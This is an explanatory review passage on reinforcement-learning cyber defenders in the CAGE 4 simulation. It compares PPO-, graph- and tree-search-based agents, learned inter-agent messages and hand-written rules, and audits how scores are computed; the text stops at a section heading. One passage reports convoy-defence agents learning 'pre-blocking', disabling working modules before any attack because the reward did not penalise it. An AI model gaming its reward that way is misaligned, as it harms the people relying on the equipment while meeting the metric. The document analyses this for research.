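H-MARL, KEEP and several later CAGE 4 defenders learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes a policy's probabilities directly. Each defender has an actor, which is its policy, and training adds a critic, which predicts the total reward to come. After a batch of episodes, the training program compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. The difference is the action's advantage, *Â*. PPO then adjusts the actor to increase the average of

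min(ρ*Â*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *Â*),

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip limits ρ to a narrow range, so that one lucky batch can't transform the policy. With ε = 0.2, if A restored with probability 10% and the result was good, PPO gains nothing by raising that probability beyond 12% in the same update.

In independent PPO, each defender's critic receives only what that defender observes. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), a shared critic receives information about the whole network during training, and the defenders don't use it afterwards. Suppose an outage in the server zone loses 10 points while A is restoring an office machine. The shared critic can predict the loss from the outage, so training doesn't penalise A's restore for it. A critic limited to the office zone has no information about the outage, so training penalises whatever A was doing at the time.

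A shared critic can also represent any table of rewards, because its predictions don't have to follow a sum or a one-way relationship. But the actors still face the 25% threshold. When restoring carries a high penalty and both defenders restore 10% of the time, the critic correctly predicts −10.16, but A averages −10.7 when it restores. The resulting advantage of −0.54 makes restoring even rarer. Two defenders that started out restoring half the time would be safely above the threshold, but an untrained CAGE 4 defender has so many actions that it restores any particular host only about 1% of the time.

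Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, compared shared and separate critics on CAGE 4. They expected separate critics to suit it, because each defender acts in its own zones and events elsewhere would only distort its critic's estimates. The team with the shared critic did better during training, but in the final evaluation it scored about 66 points lower than the team with separate critics. It also did worse against three other versions of the attacker. Singh and colleagues suggest that the actors could not use the shared information once they had to act alone.

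This is weak evidence against MAPPO. The baseline may have been MADDPG, an older method whose critic receives every defender's actions as well as the state. The critic in this test received those inputs, and Singh and colleagues' 2025 conference version labels the same baseline MADDPG. Luck in training could also produce a gap of this size. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three random starting points with a partly repaired version of its training program, the results differed by up to 126.7 points.

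### H-MARL: a master policy and its specialists

Singh and colleagues' own design, H-MARL, splits each defender's decision into two steps. A master policy first chooses a kind of task, then a sub-policy for that task chooses the action and the host. The "investigate" sub-policy analyses hosts and sets up decoys. The "recover" sub-policy removes malicious processes and restores machines. Each sub-policy receives only the information relevant to its task, so the "recover" sub-policy receives information about hosts with clear signs of compromise but not the other alerts.

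H-MARL also gives the defenders more information. It stores each alert until a recovery action has dealt with it. It also adds indicators of compromise, such as a malicious file found by analysis or an address that contacted a decoy, and ranks them by how far the attack has progressed. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of these additions on ordinary independent PPO. Storing alerts improved the reward by 12%, evidence of malicious files by another 42%, and decoy contacts by a further 11%. They gave every method in their main comparison the same information, so the extra information doesn't explain why H-MARL did better there.

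There are three versions:

- H-MARL Expert uses a hand-written master policy: if a host shows indicators of compromise, recover; otherwise investigate. PPO trains only the sub-policies, each on the steps in which it acted.
- H-MARL Meta takes those trained sub-policies, freezes them, and trains a master policy to choose between them.
- H-MARL Collective trains the master and the sub-policies together from the start.

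In the two-defender example, the Expert rule sends both defenders to recovery as soon as each has found a malicious file on its machine. Neither has to learn whether the other will act, so the threshold hardly matters.

The table compares the versions with independent PPO. Results are averages over 100 episodes against the standard CAGE 4 attacker. A recovery is useful if the machine was compromised and wasted (a false positive) if it was clean. Precision is the share of recoveries that were useful.

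| | Expert | Meta | Collective | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean machines | 81% | 77% | 85% | 77% |
| Steps a machine stays compromised | 45 | 63 | 36 | 56 |
| Useful recoveries | 6.1 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Wasted recoveries | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 28.0 |
| Precision | 73% | 61% | 37% | 27% |
| Times the attacker stopped the critical service | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Total reward | −130 | −182 | −256 | −180 |

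Meta and independent PPO earned almost the same reward, but independent PPO wasted over seven times as many recoveries, a difference an organisation would notice at once. Collective kept the most machines clean but had the worst reward, because the attacker stopped the critical service twice as often as under Expert. The share of clean machines is therefore a poor guide to whether the important ones kept working.

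These percentages are useful for comparing designs within one experiment, but figures from different papers may not be comparable. Rice and colleagues found that the precision of the same restores depends on whether they are judged by the network's true state or by the evidence the defender had.

The best version, Expert, uses a hand-written master policy, so this is only partly a success for learning. Its rule works because indicators of compromise are reliable in CAGE 4 and acting on them promptly is nearly always right. To test a case without such a rule, Singh and colleagues added a third sub-policy that blocks and allows traffic. They had no firm rule for when blocking is worth the interruption to users, so when no host showed signs of compromise, they had Expert investigate 75% of the time and control traffic 25% of the time. This made Expert unstable, and Meta did better. When they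 removed the penalty for failed connections and had the attacker scan other zones more often, Expert recovered, and the defenders blocked traffic four times as often.

Splitting the task also makes some of the training reusable. The recovery sub-policy worked against new versions of the attacker without retraining, because a malicious file means much the same thing whichever version left it. The investigation sub-policy needed brief extra training, since each version triggers a different pattern of alerts. Meta's master policy trained three to five times faster than a single policy trained from scratch.

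### Layers of agents in a vehicle convoy

*Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (Cheah, Stone and colleagues, 2024) tests Co-Decyber, which has a similar division, on a simulated convoy of military trucks. Each part of a truck's electronics, such as its navigation module, has a node of one or more agents. Each low-level agent handles one type of defence, such as disconnecting a module or resetting the navigation. If a node has several low-level agents, an aggregation agent decides between them. Cheah and colleagues preferred this to a flat team because agents that exchange information as equals would receive it one time step late, and designers would have to train them as a fixed group. They also trained each agent alongside many versions of its teammates, so that it wouldn't rely on one partner's behaviour.

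In the main test, an attacker inside the truck's network sends false GPS positions to divert the convoy. The navigation module rejects positions far from its current estimate, so once it has accepted the false ones, it rejects the true ones. One agent has to cut off the source and another has to reset the navigation. Like the pair of restores in the example, these actions work only together. A pair of agents succeeded when the attack came from the media system or from one of the two GPS modules. When it came from the other GPS module, the first agent disconnected a distance sensor instead, and the defence failed. The second agent had learned to reset the navigation whatever it observed.

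The reward depended only on whether trucks arrived, whether they were on time and whether they still had their cargo. One of the first things all the agents learned was to disable or block modules at the start, before any attack. Cheah and colleagues call this "pre-blocking". It was a valid solution because the reward didn't penalise switching off working equipment, but it left the other agents with nothing to learn from, and they ended up doing nothing. To counter this, the researchers varied the training data and gave the agents more information. They also plan to add a reward for keeping systems available.

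### KEEP: the network as a graph

An ordinary neural network has a fixed list of inputs, with a place for each host. What it learns about the host in place 3 doesn't carry over to place 4, and it can't handle more hosts than the list has places. This was already a problem in CAGE Challenge 2, an earlier contest with a single defender and a fixed network of 13 machines. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) built several PPO-based defenders for the contest, one of which took second place. All of them did worse on networks they had not seen.

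KEEP, an entry in the 2024 CAGE 4 competition, avoids fixed places by treating the network as a graph. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the design. Hosts, subnets, files and open connections are nodes, and links between nodes show which belong together or can communicate. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it, such as a host's operating system. A graph layer then replaces each node's numbers *h*ᵥ with

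*h*ᵥ′ = σ(*W* × average of *h* over node *v* and its neighbours + *b*),

where σ is a simple nonlinear function and training sets the weights *W* and *b*. Every node uses the same weights, so neither the number of hosts nor their order matters. With two layers, each host's numbers reflect everything up to two links away.

Another small neural network, also the same for every host, turns each host's numbers into one score per action. The defender converts all the scores into probabilities of choosing each action. With four possible actions per host, ten hosts give 40 scores, and an eleventh host can be added without retraining, which gives four more. For firewall changes, KEEP combines the numbers of the two subnets involved and scores the link between them in the same way.

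A host's scores might not reflect a worse problem more than two links away. King and colleagues therefore summarise the whole graph as a weighted average over its hosts, with weights learned in training, and attach this summary to each host's numbers before scoring. In CAGE 4, the summary covers only the zones the defender can see, plus whatever teammates report.

King and colleagues first tested the design with single defenders. In a simple simulator, they trained defenders on one random network of 40 machines and tested them on 50 new networks. The graph defender averaged 0.996, where 1 is perfect, and two fixed-list defenders averaged 0.17 and 0.20. On CAGE Challenge 2's standard network, the competition's top two entries, which used fixed lists, did slightly better than the graph defender. Shuffling the order of the hosts changed the graph defender's score by less than 2%, but the score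 of a version that joined its hosts' numbers into a fixed list fell almost to the level of random actions. Adding eight user machines, which nearly doubled the number the attacker could target, lowered the graph defender's score.

The graph solves the problem of changing layouts but doesn't change how teammates learn. King and colleagues trained the five CAGE 4 defenders independently with PPO, so A and B in the two-defender example would still face the 25% threshold. Even so, the defender with the largest area learned to analyse hosts more often than the other four, which concentrated on firewall rules.

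KEEP's training program also has two quirks that its design doesn't explain. Rice and colleagues found that it generates 25 episodes for each update but learns from only five, and that it trains on a single network layout. When they trained it once on fresh layouts instead, it scored lower for most of the training but finished 70.4 points ahead. This result fits King and colleagues' case for learning general rules about networks, though a single run could easily be misleading.

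### Tree search and other designs since 2024

The results from CyMARL, Co-Decyber and the original H-MARL paper all date from 2023 and 2024, and later designs mostly reuse the same parts. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) combines PPO with a graph network, as KEEP does, but compresses the computer network into a fixed-size summary and gives the defender a short, fixed list of actions that a person can interpret.

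Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ACDZero*, add planning. A defender using PPO reacts to what it has observed, whereas ACDZero first tries out possible sequences of actions in a model of the network that it has learned. For each decision it runs 16 imagined sequences. At every point in a sequence it takes the action with the highest

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* *P*(*s*, *a*) √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

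*Q* is the average result of that action so far, *P* is the probability that the current policy gives the action, *N*(*s*) is the number of earlier choices at this point, *N*(*s*, *a*) is how many of them were this action, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. When a sequence ends, the program estimates the value of the situation it has reached and uses that estimate to update the average result of each action in the sequence.

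The search results then become training targets. If 12 of the 16 sequences begin with restoring a certain host, training pushes the policy towards restoring that host with probability 75%. The policy gradually learns to reproduce the search results, so the defender can later act without searching.

Each ACDZero defender searches over its own actions, so its model has to learn what its teammates usually do. If defender B mostly waits, defender A's model would predict that restoring alone fails, and A's search would favour waiting too. This kind of planning helps defenders account for delayed effects, such as those of a restore, much more than it helps them coordinate.

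Li and colleagues report a mean score of −150 for ACDZero, against −194 for KEEP. They call this a 29.2% improvement, but that is roughly the gap divided by ACDZero's loss. Measured against KEEP's loss, the improvement is 23%. The gap is also much smaller than the spread in scores Rice and colleagues found when they retrained KEEP, so researchers would need several training runs of each design to attribute the gap to the search.

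A hierarchical defender published in 2026 has a similar problem. Rice and colleagues note that it is compared with H-MARL Meta rather than the stronger H-MARL Expert. They also note that the papers on this defender and ACDZero each attribute the difference from a previously published score to their own method. *No One Architecture Fits All*, an October 2026 study of simulated attackers, still describes H-MARL Expert as the strongest known published defender for CAGE 4.

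## What do learning defenders tell each other, and does it help?

Defenders that each see one part of a network can share information in three ways. They can pool their observations, send short messages whose meanings a designer has fixed in advance, or learn what to send while they learn how to act. Defenders that learned their messages did much better in some simulator tests, but those tests also changed which actions the defenders could take, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the messages.

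Pooling loses the least information, but it takes the most bandwidth and gives every defender more inputs to learn from. In CAGE 4, the alert flags for one zone take up 32 bits, and the seven defended zones have 224 flags in total. A defender can send 8 bits per step, so it would need four steps to pass on the flags for one zone. The headquarters defender would need twelve steps for its three zones, and many of the alerts would be out of date by then. Similarly, network operations centres often strictly limit how much data human responders may request, because the requests could overwhelm the network (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025, *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*).

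### What fits into eight bits

Eight bits give 2⁸ = 256 possible messages. TTCP left their meaning to the competitors, and every message consists of zeros unless a team fills it in. The messages get through regardless of what the firewalls block. One possible encoding divides the bits like this:

| Bits | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Which zone the message is about | The seven defended zones and the contractor network |
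| 4–5 | How sure the sender is that the attacker is there | No sign, an alert, strong evidence, confirmed |
| 6–8 | What the sender is doing about it | Nothing, analysing, setting up a decoy, removing, restoring, blocking, allowing (one value is spare) |

The message doesn't need to name its sender, because each teammate has its own place in the receiver's observation.

Suppose Phase 1 is about to end, and the defender of Restricted Zone A finds a malicious file on a server. It starts a restore and sends "Restricted Zone A, confirmed, restoring". The defender of Operational Zone A receives this one step later, when the restore has four steps left. Its zone's only permitted connection to the rest of the network runs through Restricted Zone A, and it can block that route until the restore is finished. Assume, for illustration, that:

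- blocking loses 2 points per step in failed connections, or 8 points in total;
- an attacker in Restricted Zone A has a 30% chance of getting into Operational Zone A during those four steps;
- an attacker inside Operational Zone A would lose the team 60 points, because Phase 2A is about to raise most penalties there to ten points.

If the attacker is in Restricted Zone A, blocking prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18 points. Let *p* be the probability that it is there, given what the neighbour knows. Blocking is worthwhile when 18*p* > 8, which means *p* is above 44%. Without the message, *p* might be 10%, and the defender should leave the route open. The message raises *p* to nearly 100%, so the defender should block, which saves the team 10 points on average. The last three bits are useful too, because they show roughly how long the block needs to last.

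A message is useful only if it can change what a teammate does. If the message had reported only an alert, *p* might have risen to 30%, and leaving the route open would still have been best. A confirmed report would also change nothing in Phase 2A, when the defender can close the route without losing points and should already have done so.

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a different encoding. Five bits show the defenders' areas from which the sender has detected malicious activity. Two give the level of compromise in the sender's own area: none, a scan or remote exploit, user-level access, or administrator-level access. The last bit shows whether the sender is busy. A message can indicate several sources at once, but in the example it wouldn't show whether the neighbour was busy for two steps or five.

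A fixed code also lets different kinds of defender work in one team. Castro and colleagues combined learned defenders based on KEEP with a language-model agent. They also tested a team of only KEEP defenders, trained with these messages, and it averaged −493 against several versions of the attacker. They didn't test KEEP without messages under the same conditions, so we can't tell from that score whether the messages helped.

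The strong CAGE 4 entries whose methods are public seem to have done well without using the channel. King and colleagues report that KEEP finished fifth and was the best entry that did not use a hand-written heuristic. Its summary of the network has room for teammates' reports, but according to Castro and colleagues the submission did not implement the messages. PUNCH Cyber's *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* describes a rule-based team that did much better than the same group's learned defenders. Each member analysed its machines in turn and restored the infected ones, without needing information from its neighbours. Other leading teams may have used the channel.

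### Learning what to send

Credit assignment is a problem for messages too, because the shared reward doesn't show whether a warning from defender A helped defender B. Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives the sender more direct feedback.

Each defender's neural network estimates the value of every action, as in Q-learning, and also produces a number *m*. This number becomes an input to the teammate's network in the next step. During training, *m* can take any value between 0 and 1, so the training program can calculate how a slightly different message would have changed the teammate's error. It then passes that information back to the sender:

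∂*L*_B/∂θ_A = ∂*L*_B/∂*m* × ∂*m*/∂θ_A.

*L*_B is the error in B's estimates, and θ_A stands for the weights that produced A's message. Suppose B's network estimates that analysing a machine is worth −4, and it turns out to be worth −2. If a larger *m* would have brought the estimate closer to −2, training adjusts A's weights to produce a larger *m* in that situation. After training, the program rounds *m* to 0 or 1, so the defenders exchange a single bit.

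One bit could be enough to solve the earlier two-defender example, where restoring carries a large penalty and is only worthwhile if both defenders do it. If B sends a 1 only when it is about to restore, A can restore at the same time and wait when there is no 1.

Contractor and colleagues adapted DIAL to CyMARL, the environment Wiebe and colleagues had used to compare QMIX with independent learners. In the basic scenario, one defender protects two machines in a user zone, and another protects two in an operational zone. The attacker starts on another user machine, which the defenders cannot clean. It must take full control of a particular machine in the user zone before it can reach the operational zone and attack the main server.

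The results below come from *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper. Each figure is a mean score over three training runs, followed by its standard deviation. From the third row on, the tests also restrict when defenders may use certain actions. The last three keep these restrictions and the option to block traffic.

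| Test | DIAL | DIAL without messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders detect 95% of most exploits | −4.9 ± 1.4 | −5.3 ± 1.4 | −4.2 ± 1.1 |
| Defenders detect 50% | −8.2 ± 1.5 | −9.1 ± 1.7 | −7.3 ± 1.2 |
| 50%, with restricted actions | −6.4 ± 0.9 | −9.5 ± 1.5 | −7.1 ± 1.3 |
| The same, with the option to block traffic | −3.6 ± 0.8 | −16.9 ± 1.9 | −7.8 ± 1.2 |
| Adding a simulated user | −18.4 ± 1.8 | not tested | −32.7 ± 2.3 |
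| Adding a third zone and defender | −26.4 ± 1.5 | not tested | −43.4 ± 4.6 |
| Hiding half of the port scans | −68.7 ± 22.4 | not tested | −9.6 ± 1.5 |

The 2025 paper omits the table's last row and the column without messages, which are the most useful parts for judging whether the messages help.

### Did the messages make the difference?

In the first two tests, every team had the same actions available. DIAL did better with messages than without them, but only by 0.4 and 0.9 points, less than the standard deviations. Early in training, the operational defender sent warnings about scans and exploits, and the user defender acted on them. By the end of training, they had largely stopped communicating and gone back to working alone. Contractor attributes this to the networks' memory. After thousands of episodes against the same attacker, the defenders could anticipate when a machine had probably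 been compromised and restore it without a warning. Messages would probably help more against an attacker whose timing was harder to predict.

Contractor then changed the rules to give the defenders a reason to communicate. They could remove a process or restore a machine only after detecting a threat on it. A DIAL defender could analyse a machine only if it had detected a threat or received a message, and it could send a message only after detecting malicious activity on its own machines. The defenders learned to use messages to coordinate. When the operational defender noticed a port scan, a probe to find out which services a machine offers, it sent a 1. The user defender then analysed its machines, found the hidden attacker and restored the compromised machine. When blocking was allowed, the operational defender also blocked traffic from the user zone while its teammate did this.

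Under these rules, a message both carried information and allowed a DIAL defender to analyse. The comparison teams could analyse at any time, which was reasonable because a team without messages could never have received the signal to do so. But each unnecessary analysis lost the team half a point, and the rule made it harder for the DIAL defenders to waste turns that way. Some of their improvement may have come from the rule rather than from what they learned from each other. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep the rule and replace the messages with random bits sent equally often.

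The largest gap between DIAL with and without messages, 13.3 points, is misleading for another reason. The team without messages scored −9.5 when it couldn't block and −16.9 when it could. It could have stayed near −9.5 by never blocking, but it learned to block often. More than half of the gap therefore reflects a bad policy that training happened to produce.

DIAL's lead over QMIX grew with a simulated user and grew again in the larger network. These results can't isolate the effect of communicating either, because QMIX has no messages but also differs from DIAL in its learning method and its access to analysis. Contractor tested no other team without messages in the larger network.

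The last row shows how much the routine depended on reliably detecting port scans. The defenders noticed every scan in the earlier tests. When they missed half, DIAL's cooperation broke down, while QMIX lost less than 2 points compared with the blocking test. Contractor had also allowed the DIAL defenders to send messages at every step, so the missed scans may not explain all of the breakdown. Still, a team that relied on seeing scans could do badly in CAGE 4, where most of the attacker's slow scans raise no alert.

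These tests give good reason to think that a message helps when one defender has reliable evidence and another has to act on it, but they don't establish how much it helps.

### Learning who should talk to whom

In the two-defender version of DIAL, each message has only one possible recipient. With more defenders, a team also has to decide who needs to hear from whom. Hu and colleagues' CommFormer method (2024) learns this during training. Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah applied it to CyMARL in *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026).

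CommFormer represents the team as a graph in which each link is a one-way channel between two defenders. For *N* defenders, a setting *S* limits the number of open links to *S* × *N*². With three defenders and *S* = 1/3, for example, at most three links can be open. Training adjusts the choice of links and the neural network's weights together.

The network then decides how much weight defender *i* should give to information from defender *j*. In simplified form, the weight is

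*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₗ),

where *q*ᵢ is a list of numbers computed from the receiver's observation, *k*ⱼ is one computed from the sender's, and the sum runs over every open link to *i*. A closed link has a weight of zero. This calculation, called attention, lets a defender give more weight to a teammate that has just seen a scan than to one that has seen nothing.

The defenders then choose their actions one after another, and each choice becomes an input to the next. In the two-defender example, B would already know whether A had chosen to restore when it made its own choice. This helps them coordinate even if the messages contain nothing useful.

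Popa and colleagues first used the same six-machine network and attacker as Contractor, with half of the exploits undetected. Over 20 million training steps, scores averaged −6.54 ± 5.11 for CommFormer and −7.9 ± 14.39 for DIAL. CommFormer settled on a good policy nearly four times faster. Because these averages cover the training period, a method that learns faster gets a better average even if both methods end up equally good. CommFormer's best results were around −4, close to the −3.6 that Contractor reported for a trained DIAL team. Popa and colleagues describe the overall performance as comparable.

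In the second test, two defenders could analyse, remove and restore in their own zones, and a third controlled the firewall. The firewall defender could only see which zones were blocked, yet it learned to block traffic after a teammate detected a scan. It must have been using information from its teammates, which is better evidence of communication than a score. But it needed that information only because the designers had split a job one person could do, noticing a scan and blocking traffic, into two roles. The team averaged −9.18 ± 8.89 over 5 million training steps, worse than the team without a separate firewall defender, but the comparison is rough because its training was shorter.

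The third test gave every machine its own defender, alongside the firewall defender. Some defenders began to analyse and restore their machines purely because of what their teammates had observed. Training was unstable, and Popa and colleagues raised the penalty for unnecessary analysis and reduced the penalty for well-coordinated blocks, so scores from this test are not comparable with the earlier ones. The best results exceeded the baselines, but performance became unstable again late in training.

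Popa and colleagues do not report a run of CommFormer with its links closed. Measuring how much the messages contribute would require closing those links, preventing the defenders from seeing each other's choices, and then restoring the two sources of information one at a time.

### Bandwidth and delay

Contractor and colleagues present DIAL's single bit as a large saving over methods that need the state of the whole network. In operation, it does use much less bandwidth than a team that pools its observations, but slightly more than QMIX, whose trained defenders send no messages. Sending more than one bit didn't improve DIAL's results, probably because the attacker always followed much the same path and there was little else to report.

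Bandwidth is unlikely to be the main obstacle for messages this short. Five CAGE 4 defenders that each produce 8 bits per step generate 20,000 bits in an episode, or 2.5 kilobytes, not counting the copies sent to each of four teammates. Delay can matter more. In Contractor's tests, the operational defender had to notice the scan, send a warning in the next step and wait another step for it to arrive. Its teammate then needed two more steps to analyse and restore the machine. The attacker could start its exploit immediately after the scan, so Contractor added the option to block.

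The delay would be longer in CAGE 4, where most actions take several steps. Even if a warning arrived one step after a scan, the neighbour would not finish analysing and restoring until step eight, twice as long as the attacker needs for an exploit. A warning is therefore more useful there for closing a route, which is much quicker, than for asking a teammate to clean up in time. CommFormer adds a further delay on a real network because each defender has to wait for those before it to choose.

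### Can people read the messages?

An analyst who has to approve or investigate a team's actions needs to know what its members told each other. Contractor chose DIAL partly because its messages are separate outputs that people can record, whereas several other methods exchange information inside the hidden layers of a neural network. Each message was only one bit, so Contractor could compare it with what the sender had observed and what the receiver did next.

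Longer exchanges are much harder to interpret, because the meaning of a bit can depend on the ones before it. In one of Foerster and colleagues' original tests of DIAL, two agents each saw a digit and had to work out the other's. They learned a code that took four steps, so an observer could not have identified the digit from a single bit. A learned code that spread CAGE 4 messages over four steps would have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences. With CommFormer, people can record which links are open, but the messages sent over them are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. Popa and colleagues used logs of the defenders' behaviour to infer what they had communicated.

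When defenders use a fixed code, an analyst can read each message directly and check it against the sender's alerts, which also makes it easier to spot a false message from a compromised teammate. Receivers can still misread messages. In Castro and colleagues' tests, language-model agents sometimes attributed a message to the wrong defender.

Designers can take a middle course by fixing roughly what a message can mean and letting training determine when agents send it and how they respond. Contractor's restricted version of DIAL was close to this. A defender could send a 1 only after detecting malicious activity on its own machines, so people knew before training began what kind of event every warning would indicate.

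## Do teams of learned defenders beat hand-written rules?

In the CAGE 4 competition, entries that used hand-written heuristics took the first four places, and KEEP, the best learned entry, came fifth of 14. Learned defenders published since then have closed most of the gap, but the strongest of them relies on a hand-written rule for its main decision. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

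This result reversed the pattern of earlier challenges. A learned defender won the first CAGE Challenge, which had only one defender. *Beyond CAGE* explains that PPO trained one policy against each of two scripted attackers, and a third policy chose between them. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this defender lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against the more damaging attacker. A single step with the main server compromised would have lost it 10. In the second challenge, a baseline PPO defender also clearly beat a rule that only restored machines. CAGE 4 was harder, with five defenders, a new layout in every episode and actions that take several steps. The hand-written rules entered in it were also much better.

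### The scores

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) cites Kiely and colleagues, who ran the competition, as reporting average scores of −113 ± 35 for the best rule-based entry and −193 ± 84 for the best learned one. The leaderboard that Rice and colleagues consulted for their audit gives the same two scores to more decimal places. The table adds the main results published since, including HC-MARL, a hierarchical design from 2026.

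| Defender | How it decides | Score | ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Does nothing | −6,592.68 | 1,340 |
| Competition winner, 2024 | Hand-written rules | −113.81 | 35 |
| Second place, 2024 | Hand-written heuristics | −118.46 | not given |
| KEEP, 2024 | Learned | −193.68 | 84 |
| H-MARL Expert | Learned, under a hand-written master rule | −129.53 | 44.60 |
| H-MARL Meta | Learned | −181.62 | not given |
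| ACDZero, 2026 | Learned, with tree search | −150.03 | 19.85 |
| HC-MARL, two levels, 2026 | Learned, with a built-in limit on its actions | −131.6 | not given |
| HC-MARL, three levels, 2026 | The same | −146.2 | not given |

Even KEEP avoids losing about 97% of the points that an undefended network loses, so the debate over whether hand-written rules or learned defenders do better is about the remaining 3% or so.

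H-MARL Expert would have placed third in the competition. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) calls it the strongest published defender, but it is the strongest only among those that other people can run. None of the four entries ahead of KEEP released its code, so researchers compare new designs with KEEP and H-MARL Expert and leave out the hand-written rules that beat both.

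The 2026 scores don't change the ranking, and two of them are hard to interpret. HC-MARL uses seven defenders instead of five, and its action counts include 227 to 232 restores per episode. At a penalty of one point each, those restores alone would exceed the total loss it reports. Rice and colleagues conclude that either its scores leave out the restore penalty or its defenders restored far less often in the scored runs. The ACDZero paper doesn't explain why, in its results, the version without tree search has exactly the same mean and spread as KEEP, or why that spread is about a third of what Rice and colleagues measured for KEEP.

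### What the rules contained

Silva attributes the rules' success to four things that the learned entries did not reliably discover.

The hand-written rules gave only valid orders. A CAGE 4 zone has 4 to 16 hosts, but the defender's list always has 16 places, so some possible orders refer to hosts that don't exist. Other orders go to a defender that is still busy. Both waste a turn, and a rule can exclude them in a line or two of code.

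The winning team also filtered events so that alerts weren't lost after one step. It flagged each suspicious host and kept the flag there until a defender had restored the host or removed the malicious process.

The hand-written rules controlled traffic according to the mission phase. When the phase changes, a rule only has to copy the new communication policy to the firewall, whereas a learned defender has to learn from the reward which routes to block. Early in training it blocks routes at random, which mostly interrupts legitimate users, so the reward discourages blocking before the defender has learned when a block would help.

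Finally, the rules were selective about restoring machines and removing processes. In Silva's tests, reward-only learners restored machines far too often in training, averaging 311 to 430 restores per episode.

The Expert version of H-MARL stores alerts and recovers a host only when it shows signs of compromise, but in its standard form it doesn't control traffic. It still finished within 18 points of the winner, so filtering and selective recovery probably account for more of the rules' advantage than the firewall does.

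Comparing H-MARL Expert with Meta is also the closest thing to a controlled test of rules against learning, because they share sub-policies and differ only in the master policy. Expert's is a very simple hand-written rule, while Meta's is learned. Expert scored about 52 points better, even though Meta could have learned the same rule.

### What goes into a score

Rice and colleagues began their audit by rerunning the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP scored −191.34 (95% interval −202.61 to −180.07) and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34 (95% interval −140.61 to −122.08). Both intervals contain the published scores, so the rerun reproduced the original results. The audit then examined what the scores measure.

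#### The charge for restoring

The simulator discards orders to busy defenders, which its maintainers have confirmed is intended. But it still deducts one point if the discarded order was a restore, so a defender that orders a restore and repeats the order in each of the next four steps loses five points for one restored machine. The documentation's reward tables don't list this deduction.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their code reads a "busy" flag that the documented observation leaves out. Rice and colleagues switched this check off and ran the same 100 episodes again:

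| | With the check | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

For H-MARL Expert, the actions the simulator carried out were identical in every step of all 100 episodes. The network went through the same events, but the score more than doubled in size. Without the checks, the two defenders would be only 4.49 points apart.

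The charge matters even for a defender that never wastes an order. KEEP orders 77.46 restores per episode, so the charge makes up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL Expert orders 37.20, which is 27.3% of its loss. If we leave the charge out,

KEEP: −187.32 + 77.46 = −109.86

H-MARL Expert: −136.43 + 37.20 = −99.23

and the gap between them shrinks from about 51 points to about 11. An organisation might well want to penalise restores, since each one takes a machine offline. But a reader who sees a 51-point gap would probably assume that H-MARL Expert keeps the attacker out much better, when most of the gap comes from its restoring fewer machines.

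This may also explain part of the winner's lead of about 78 points over KEEP. If the winning rules restored machines as rarely as H-MARL Expert does, around 40 of those points would come from the charge for restoring machines. Nobody outside the winning team can check this without the code.

Another of the audit's tests shows how much the penalty for restoring hosts can hide better defence. Rice and colleagues gave KEEP a supervisor, which is a script that can see which hosts are really compromised and orders their defenders to restore them. When the supervisor sent orders only to idle defenders, the team scored −192.84, slightly worse than KEEP alone, though the difference could be chance. Without the penalty, the supervised team would have been about 31 points ahead. Knowing exactly where the attacker was did help, but the penalty for the extra restores offset the gain.

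#### Chance in a single score

KEEP picks each action at random, using the probabilities its policy assigns. The official evaluation fixes the random choices that generate the network but not those that pick the actions, so running the same defender twice produces two different scores.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect by running the same 100 episodes four times with different draws. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between runs of the same episode and 21.03 points between episodes. The policy's own draws therefore account for

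59.39² ÷ (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

of the variance in KEEP's results. The 95% interval is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes have a very large effect. In the median episode, the standard deviation between runs was 36.5 points, and in the most variable one it was 335.4. Without the five most variable episodes, the share is 72%.

Averaging over 100 episodes reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The standard error, which indicates how far an average is likely to be from its true value, is

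√((59.39² + 21.03²) ÷ 100) = 6.3 points.

Two runs of the same KEEP policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. The competition's top two entries were 4.65 points apart, so if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, we can't tell which was better. The winner's 17.5-point lead over H-MARL Expert is more convincing. If the winner's ± 35 is the standard deviation across 100 episodes, its standard error is 3.5. H-MARL Expert's is 2.9, so the lead is about four times their combined standard error.

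The random draws also help KEEP. When Rice and colleagues made it always take its most probable action, its score fell to −552.22. A policy that always does the same thing in the same situation may keep repeating an action that isn't working, and a random draw can lead it to try another.

#### Training it again

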